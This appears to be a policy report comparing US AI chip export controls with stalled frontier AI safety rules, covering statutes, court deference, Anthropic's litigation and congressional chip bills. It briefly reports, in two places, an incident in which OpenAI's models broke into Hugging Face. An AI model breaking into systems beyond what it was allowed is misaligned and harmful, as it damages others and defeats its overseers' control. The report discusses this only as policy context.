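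Even if the export control on model weights had survived, it would have been a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it only limited where weights could go. A developer could still have offered an untested model to every customer in the United States.

### What no statute clearly allowed

The government had only partial legal authority over AI. It could ask developers for information and restrict what they sent abroad, but no existing statute clearly let it set safety standards for models sold at home or block their release.

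The Trump administration ran into a problem of legal authority in spring 2026, when it considered reviewing powerful AI models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that it had no authority to make such reviews mandatory and suggested a voluntary system run by existing agencies. An executive at the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

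The voluntary review in Trump's June order stayed below that ceiling, although the order also told agencies to issue binding guidance on cybersecurity, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions that year still amounted to an unofficial licensing system, partly because it used export law against Anthropic. If so, companies had unusually little guidance. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered, whereas the chip controls have published thresholds.

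The DPA might give the government more power over developers than Biden used, though not obviously for safety. Biden used it to ask about safeguards, but it could turn out to be more useful for removing them. In 2026 the Defense Department wanted AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with Anthropic's limits on how customers could use its model, Claude. A Lawfare analysis examined whether the government could use the DPA to demand Claude without those limits, or even make Anthropic retrain it without its safety restrictions. The answer depends largely on whether the act can force a company to make a product it does not already make. Either demand would be meant to get a product for national defence rather than to keep a dangerous one off the market.

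Some members of Congress also seem to think the government needs new powers. In July 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The group cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

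A determined president could probably have stretched existing law further. Biden's use of the DPA was already a stretch, and few people in 2018 would have expected ECRA to become the main tool of AI policy. But the further an agency goes beyond a law's obvious purpose, the better a company's chances of challenging it. Blocking the release of an American product to American customers would have gone far beyond the purpose of these laws.

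### Quick to make and quick to undo

Speed may have helped the chip controls survive as well as start. They had been in force for more than two years when Trump returned to office, long enough for Nvidia to redesign its products and for members of Congress to get used to defending them. At that point, the Diffusion Rule was five days old and the AI reporting rule was still a proposal. If BIS had started on either a year earlier, Trump might have found it harder to drop. But the mandatory survey was dropped even though it had been running for almost a year.

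The new administration inherited the same powers under ECRA, the DPA and IEEPA that Biden had used. It kept most of the China chip controls and discarded or neglected the other rules. The statutes cannot explain that choice, because they allowed all of these rules both before and after January 2025.

ECRA's exemption from the APA also makes export controls easier to loosen. An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary regulation usually has to propose the repeal, take comments and give its reasons, which gives the rule's supporters time to organise. BIS can loosen export controls without these steps. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought BIS had again used is-informed letters to do this. BIS did not have to consult the public before stopping the sales or before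 reversing that decision four months later.

BIS can weaken a control without changing the rule, by granting licences freely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that during six months in 2020 and 2021, BIS refused less than 1% of licence applications for sales to Huawei and SMIC, although both companies were on the Entity List. Members of Congress who wanted chip controls that a president could not bargain away therefore had to pass a bill, which BIS had not needed for its 2022 controls.

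## Do courts give national security rules an easier passage?

Courts are less likely to strike down national security rules than other rules, and ECRA further protects export controls by closing off the usual way of challenging an agency. But no chip company appears to have asked a court to overturn the chip controls, and no court has struck down a frontier AI safety rule. Court rulings therefore did not directly cause the chip controls to become binding or the safety rules to stall, though companies and officials may have acted on how they expected judges to rule.

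### What a company can still argue under ECRA

A company that challenges a federal regulation in court normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The judge examines the agency's evidence and can cancel the rule if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, for instance by ignoring an important objection or changing its policy without explanation. Companies can win on this last ground even when the agency had the power to issue the rule.

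The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts actions under ECRA from court review under the APA. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, pointed out that only one major export control statute before ECRA, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had a similar bar.

A textile company brought the leading case on what remains. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labour. The company denied this and also argued that ECRA allowed listings over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights.

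In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the company could ask only for "ultra vires" review. To win, it had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear, specific prohibition in the statute; an ordinary misreading of the law would not be enough. Katsas quoted an earlier judge who had called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He applied further deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. ECRA also has a catch-all clause allowing other necessary actions, so the company failed to get the listing suspended.

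American companies face the same standard. Eleven days earlier, the same court had ruled against the delivery company FedEx, which challenged Commerce's power to penalise it for unknowingly carrying illegal exports. FedEx argued that it should face a test that was easier to meet because Congress had ruled out only APA review, but the judges disagreed.

Companies can still make constitutional claims, but these are of little use to a chip seller because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. In a law review comment on the Entity List, Moloney (2025) writes that companies often get little explanation for being listed and proposes that the government give them fact-based reasons.

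The bar on review probably matters a good deal, judging by another list that ECRA does not cover. The Defense Department names Chinese military companies operating in the United States, and those companies can sue under the APA. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its designation under an earlier version of the list, and the department then dropped it. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly in favour of the drone maker DJI and ordered further proceedings in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). If Chinese companies can get this far against the Defense Department, Nvidia might have had a reasonable chance against BIS had it been able to sue under the APA.

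### The deference that judges developed themselves

Judges are cautious about national security even where Congress allows ordinary review. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review the merits of the refusal, because the executive was responsible for predicting who might endanger secrets.

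Thirty years later, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the justices voted 5 to 4 to uphold restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The challengers pointed to Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The majority thought the restrictions' plausible connection to national security was enough.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is closer to AI because it involved a technology company and free speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, giving substantial weight to the government's prediction that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million American users. But Trump then put off enforcing the law for about a year, when it was hardly binding by the tests used in this report.

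Deference depends partly on how the government justifies a rule, so a frontier safety rule defended on national security grounds could benefit from the same precedents. If Congress let the government block a model because it could help foreign hackers attack power stations, judges would have good reason to treat the law as a national security measure. BIS made this kind of argument for its 2024 reporting proposal.

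### What a domestic AI rule would face

An AI rule based on an old statute would be much easier to challenge in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If BIS claimed that the DPA allowed it to set safety standards for AI models, it could no longer win just by showing that its reading was reasonable.

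The agency would also face the major questions doctrine, under which it needs clear permission from Congress for actions of unusual economic or political importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that courts are especially suspicious when an agency finds a major new power in an old statute. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* lists three Biden administration policies that courts blocked under the doctrine, on student loans, emissions and COVID-19 vaccination. An AI model licensing system based on the DPA, a 1950 statute, would be an obvious next target.

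Neither doctrine would stop Congress from authorizing safety rules, though. A statute that plainly lets the Commerce Department block a dangerous model would give it the clear permission that judges look for. Fear of these doctrines can help explain why presidents have not imposed safety standards by themselves, but not why Congress has passed no safety law.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits Congress and the states as well as agencies. It also led to the best-known defeat for export controls. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption much like a weapon, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a federal judge agreed that code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by 2 to 1. The majority objected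 that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that applicants could not count on a prompt court decision, both of which are still largely true of export licensing.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did, and they never issued a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

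AI developers could argue that model weights deserve the same protection as source code. The comparison is imperfect because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A court might still protect the answers a model gives, or a researcher's decision to publish its weights. Nvidia has no similar argument, since selling a chip is not speech. This difference would remain even if Congress wrote a very clear safety law.

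Disclosure laws raise another free speech problem, because they force companies to say things. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it publish opinions on a contested subject, catastrophic risk. California would answer that it is asking for facts about the safety of a commercial product, and that states have more freedom to require such facts.

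No company appears to have brought such a case against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The closest is xAI's December 2025 suit against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. Courts struck down two California laws on election deepfakes in 2025, one on free speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms. Those laws restricted what people could post, so the rulings are weak evidence of whether a state can require safety reports.

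### When the government loses on national security

The most important recent defeat for a president claiming emergency powers came in February 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports. The majority said that no federal law treats a power to regulate as a power to tax.

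Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues thought the major questions doctrine applied even to emergency powers and tariffs that affect foreign affairs. Three other justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so Roberts's view is not binding. Cato supports limits of this kind. It argues that almost any policy, including technology policy, has some foreign dimension, and that without them a president could use foreign affairs to rewrite domestic law.

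The chip controls look fairly safe from this ruling. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" imports and exports, and the justices left that power alone. Oddly, this means a president can block a trade under IEEPA but cannot put a tariff on it. ECRA authorizes the controls even more directly, by telling the Commerce Department to list sensitive goods and license their export.

Anthropic's litigation with the Defense Department is a closer test of how judges treat security claims against an AI company. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The government used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

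In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

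The judge accepted that the government deserved deference on security but found that its behaviour contradicted its claims. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to compel Anthropic's services, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately afterwards, his department was still trying to agree a contract with Anthropic. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute, including by trying to stop defence contractors from doing any business with it.

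The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that officials usually reserve the label for companies from adversary countries and that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

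On 25 September the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, and says the reasons came largely from an under secretary's memo. This was apparently the memo the Californian judge had found so thin. Katsas, who wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion, also wrote this one.

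On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, how much judges defer to the executive seems to depend heavily on which of them hear a company's case.

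Neither of these statutes has ECRA's bar on APA review, so Anthropic could at least make judges examine the government's evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models most likely rested on ECRA. If so, Anthropic would have had a much narrower case against that order.

### Can the government charge for an export licence?

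The government's 15% share of H20 sales is probably the part of the chip policy most likely to lose in court. In the tariff ruling, the majority read IEEPA narrowly partly because the Constitution bans taxes on exports. It reasoned that if "regulate" included taxing, the statute would also authorise those unconstitutional taxes.

If the government called the 15% a fee, it would be making an argument similar to one the Supreme Court unanimously rejected in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). That case concerned a charge for maintaining harbours, set as a percentage of the cargo's value. Because the charge did not match exporters' use of the harbours, the justices treated it as a tax. A share of Nvidia's revenue has even less to do with the cost of processing a licence.

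A better defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. But a company's agreement is weaker evidence of consent when it cannot legally make the sale without agreeing. The ban on export taxes also limits what the government may do, so an exporter's consent might not be enough to waive the ban.

ECRA also bans licence fees, which is the kind of specific prohibition a company needs for an ultra vires claim, so this might be a rare case where such a claim had a chance. The government would presumably say that it was taking a share of the sales and charging nothing for the application.

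The 25% charge on the H200 is easier to defend in court because the government collects it as an import tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which explicitly mentions duties. The tariff ruling concerned only IEEPA. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is a disguised export tax, because the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported.

It is hard to see who would bring the case. The government's share was tiny compared with the sales Nvidia hoped to make, and if Nvidia won, it might avoid the payment but lose the licence. Someone who thinks the deal is unconstitutional usually cannot sue unless they can show that it has harmed them personally.

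### Why chip companies have not sued

A company that depends on BIS has reasons not to sue besides poor odds. Nvidia would need the bureau's cooperation on other products and countries while fighting it in court. Similar concerns probably help explain why the plaintiffs in the tariff cases were seven small businesses and twelve states, not large companies that regularly ask the president for favours. Anthropic sued the Defense Department only after the department had moved to cut it off, when the company had less to lose.

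Lawsuits are also slow compared with the chip business. The D.C. Circuit ruled two years after Changji Esquel was listed, and decided only whether to suspend the listing while the case continued. A new AI chip may be close to obsolete within two years. Nvidia released redesigned chips and received its H20 licences in much less time.

The October 2022 rule would probably have survived even ordinary APA review. ECRA directs the Commerce Department to restrict exports of listed goods, and a judge would have been reluctant to dismiss the military risks of advanced chips. The handling of the H20 looks more vulnerable. Under the APA, a judge could have asked why the risk that BIS cited when it stopped the sales no longer justified blocking them four months later.

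The bar on judicial review covers decisions to allow chip sales as well as decisions to stop them. Opponents of the H20 or H200 sales therefore cannot use the APA to challenge the decision to allow them as arbitrary. Deference gives the president more freedom to either tighten or loosen chip controls, which fits the record since 2025 better than the idea that courts have kept the controls strict.

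Deference seems at most to have discouraged chip companies from suing and pushed them towards lobbying and redesign. AI developers did not need to win in court to avoid safety rules, because Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the federal safety bills stalled before any judge could consider them.

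## How did chip controls fare once they too needed Congress?

Congressional bills to keep chip controls strict are a fairer comparison with AI safety bills than the 2022 chip rules are, because both sets of bills needed votes. The chip bills also struggled to pass. By early December 2026, none of the five main ones had become law, although one had passed the House 369 to 22. Three of the others were close to becoming law after a scandal at Nvidia.

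### The bill that Nvidia beat

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over those in China and other countries under US arms restrictions. To get an export licence, a company such as Nvidia would have had to confirm that American customers did not want the chips and had no orders waiting. It would also have had to confirm that the export would not delay American deliveries or harm American companies operating abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

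Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that supporters said the bill would ease shortages at home. Nvidia replied that there was no evidence of American buyers struggling to get its best chips. If that was true, Nvidia could have met the bill's conditions easily, so it is a little odd that the company fought so hard. It may have disliked having to prove this for every shipment.

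The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Each chamber writes its own version, then senior members agree on a single text for both to pass. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law. But negotiators can drop a measure without a public vote, and they left the GAIN AI Act out of the final bill. The news broke in early December, on the same day Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the measure with White House backing.

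A year later, Banks complained to Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent less on this bill alone.

Senator Banks's office argued that the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the bill's main principles, in a statement reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That is fair, given the protection the rule offers to American orders. The administration had adopted part of a bill it helped to defeat, but as a rule it could withdraw without asking Congress.

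### Large majorities and slow progress

The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export, so the bill would amend ECRA to let the agency require licences for remote access and punish violations (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2025, two days after it was introduced, but the full House did not pass it until January 2026. The debate took less than 15 minutes, and all 22 votes against the bill came from Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

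The bill then went to the Senate. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a matching bill there in December 2025, which the Senate sent to the Banking Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither bill seems to have moved since. In November 2026, BIS closed part of the gap without a new law, through a rule on chip shipments to foreign data centres.

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips have a way of verifying their location, according to Legis1. The bill went ten months without a committee vote. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment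 had given the effort new urgency.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act 11 days after Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill would give Congress a say over chip sales to hostile countries, "just as it does with arms sales", as Mast put it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, 2025). The version that came out of committee also banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years.

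The House bill to curb chip sales to China was the most direct challenge to the president. Al Jazeera's *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* (2026) reported that the White House's David Sacks and a social media campaign opposed it. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that Trump's supporters saw the bill as undermining his authority. Only two Republicans on the committee, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky, voted no, and a third voted "present".

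The MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sales as tightly as the United States does. The committee approved it only 20 days after its introduction, in what lawmakers called the largest session on chip export controls in congressional history, according to The Next Web. It was the most contested of the chip bills, with eight votes against. The toolmakers' lobbying may explain the opposition, since they had more business in China to lose from this bill than Nvidia did.

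The table shows each bill's sponsors (R for Republican, D for Democrat) and the furthest vote it had reached on its own or, for the GAIN AI Act, as part of a defence bill. The sponsor counts come from Legis1, AIP's *Remote Access Security Act of 2025* and *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, and, for AI OVERWATCH, Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*.

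| Bill | Lead sponsors | Other House sponsors | Furthest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Senate: Banks (R) | (Senate bill) | Senate, as part of its 2025 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | House: Lawler (R). Senate: McCormick (R) | 8 R, 9 D | House, 369–22, January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House: Mast (R). Senate: Banks (R) | 6 R at introduction | House committee, 42–2, January 2026 |
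| Chip Security Act | House: Huizenga (R), Foster (D). Senate: Cotton (R) | 17 R and 13 D, counting the leads | House committee, 42–0, March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | House: Baumgartner (R). Senate: Ricketts (R), Kim (D) | 19 R, 9 D | House committee, 36–8, April 2026 |

In July 2026 senators prepared to add AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their version of the next defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Nvidia scandal came four months later, so it cannot explain how the bills got that far. But the GAIN AI Act had got at least as far in 2025. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

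### The Nvidia scandal

In early November 2026, reports emerged of a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

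The reports quickly changed the mood in Congress. On 12 November the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans wanted to use the defence bill to limit them. Lawmakers also criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

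House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified for about three hours before the Senate Banking Committee and publicly acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he and the company had long denied this.

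Huang did not accept that Nvidia was at fault. He testified that he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that the smuggling happened later, after other companies had built the chips into computers and sold them on. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Senators can fairly ask why Nvidia took so long, although an investigation is not a finding of guilt. PBS News reports that Huang also disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset.

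A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The argument for the chip bills does not depend on such evidence, since Congress might want tighter controls on smuggling whether or not Nvidia knew about it. But several senators distrusted Huang. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican and the Senate sponsor of the MATCH Act, said he did not believe a word of the testimony and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

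Before the hearing started, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already accepted this, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, Faisal reports. Scott had not previously signalled support for the measures, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

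### What is in the package, and will it pass?

The agreed version of AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The bill also includes language, which McCormick supports, targeting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The idea behind the Remote Access Security Act may therefore become law through this bill instead.

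The Chip Security Act now lets the Commerce Department choose between location tracking and monitoring of inventories. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help locate the chips. Because Nvidia has already built this tool, it has less reason to fight a law that requires something similar.

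The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with America's. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Servicing matters to ASML because these machines need regular maintenance and China provides about a fifth of its revenue.

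The White House does not seem to have taken a public position on the package. Its spokesman, Matthew Middleton, said after the hearing that the administration had consistently kept the most advanced chips for American companies, which could be a reason either to support the bills or to call them unnecessary. The lack of a stated position is still a change from its opposition to the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and to AI OVERWATCH in January. But it may not mean that the White House accepts the bills, since Trump called Huang twice during Huang's short absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

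As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text of the defence bill, though Faisal wrote that it might appear within days. Negotiators could still change or remove the chip measures. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. That is one person's guess, but leaving plenty of room for failure seems sensible after what happened to the GAIN AI Act.

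A veto is probably the smaller danger. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. That slightly overstates the pressure on Trump, since he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

### Does Congress defer to the president on national security?

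Presidents have more freedom in foreign and military policy than in domestic policy, and Congress often defers to them. But on chips, Congress has tried to be stricter than the president. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Trump overturned a long bipartisan consensus for keeping advanced chips from China, and members of both parties in Congress have tried to limit his new policy. Republicans took the lead on all five bills in that effort.

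But voting for a bill in committee is easier than forcing it on a president. In 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act rather than go against the White House. The Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate even though 94% of voting House members had supported it. Until the scandal, Congress did little to act on its disagreement with Trump over chips.

Republican sponsors also tried to avoid an open fight. Banks described AI OVERWATCH as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", and the House committee said the bill would write important parts of the H200 rule into law. This was partly true. Trump had not allowed Blackwell sales to China, and the bill would still let him approve the H200. But he would lose the ability to offer Blackwell to Beijing in a trade deal.

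Even that limit would expire before Trump's term does. An 18-month ban that became law in December 2026 would end in mid-2028, about seven months before he leaves office, whereas the House committee's two-year ban would have lasted until nearly the end of his term. The 30-day review could also be weak. If it follows the arms sales law, Trump could veto any resolution to block a licence, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution.

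Deference therefore poorly describes what members of Congress think about chips, though it better describes what they did before December 2026.

### What the safety bills lacked

When supporters of stricter chip controls needed new laws, they ran into many of the same obstacles as supporters of AI safety rules. This suggests that much of the early advantage of chip controls came from BIS being able to act without Congress. But the chip bills are now much closer to becoming law than the AI safety bills, so something else must be helping them.

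The chip bills won large majorities in committee, while none of the federal safety bills seems to have reached a committee vote. Age explains some of this difference. The Chip Security Act is 19 months old, and the FRONTIER Act only became a bill in July 2026. At the same pace, the FRONTIER Act would reach the Chip Security Act's current stage only in early 2028.

Congress also has less to settle in the chip bills. These bills mostly add to the duties of BIS, which already licenses chips, while the latest safety bills would create a new regulator. States do not run their own controls on chip exports to China, so the chip bills avoid the argument over whether federal law should override state law.

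The defence bill gave the chip measures a faster route than separate laws, but Congress still had to agree on what went into it. In 2025 the bill included neither the GAIN AI Act nor the proposal to override state AI laws. Huang had lobbied on both subjects during his December visit. He got the outcome he wanted on chips, but not on state laws, where he had argued to members of Congress that a mixture of rules would hold back AI.

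The Huang scandal was another factor, as Wilson's theory of entrepreneurial politics would lead one to expect. But AI safety also had alarming events in 2026, including the arrival of Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and these led to a voluntary review and several new bills. When the Huang story broke, by contrast, the chip bills had already been through committee and three of them were on their way into the defence bill, so congressional leaders mainly had to stop holding them back. A scandal seems to help much more when a bill is already waiting. If that is right, the safety bills that members wrote in 2026 could matter most after the next serious incident, even if none of them passes soon.

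The subject of the bills probably mattered as well. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, supports all three chip measures and also wants to limit AI development. In her opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), she promised to fight for AI regulation in the next Congress. But she added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had not met a single American who wanted to let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States.

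## How much did having China as a named adversary matter?

Rivalry with China helped the chip controls, because politicians who disagree about AI can still agree on keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military. It also hurt safety rules, because their opponents argue that any delay would let China catch up. But the rivalry does not determine what a president will do, since Trump loosened the chip controls in the name of beating China. The push for safety rules also grew in 2026 after incidents that involved no foreign country.

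### Threats with and without an enemy

In 1998 three scholars of international relations, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, set out a theory of securitisation to explain why governments treat some problems as matters of security and others as ordinary politics. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which applies the theory to AI policy, explains that security in this theory is a status people give to an issue rather than a fact about it. An issue gains that status when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that people would normally resist, such as using emergency powers or making rules without debate.

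The size of a danger affects how governments respond less than one might expect. Terrorists killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, while road accidents killed about 150,000 a year in Europe, North America and Central Asia alone. Yet governments used wars and emergency laws against terrorism and only traffic rules against road deaths.

The official case for the chip controls fits the theory well. In September 2022, three weeks before BIS announced the rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials then justified the rules by citing China's military modernisation and surveillance systems, as Bradford and colleagues describe. BIS also skipped the usual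 comment period on military and foreign affairs grounds, the kind of shortcut the theory predicts.

The military argument was largely about the future. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest American stealth fighter still uses a type of chip that is about 20 years old and much less advanced than those in a new iPhone. But China has used advanced American chip technology in its work on hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and code-breaking. The Chinese military has openly sought Nvidia's chips since 2019, according to a New York Times report cited in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called worries about military use overblown.

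Both parties saw China as a threat. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. All the votes against came from Democrats, but more than twice as many Democrats voted in favour. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2025, 77% of Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, had an unfavourable view of China.

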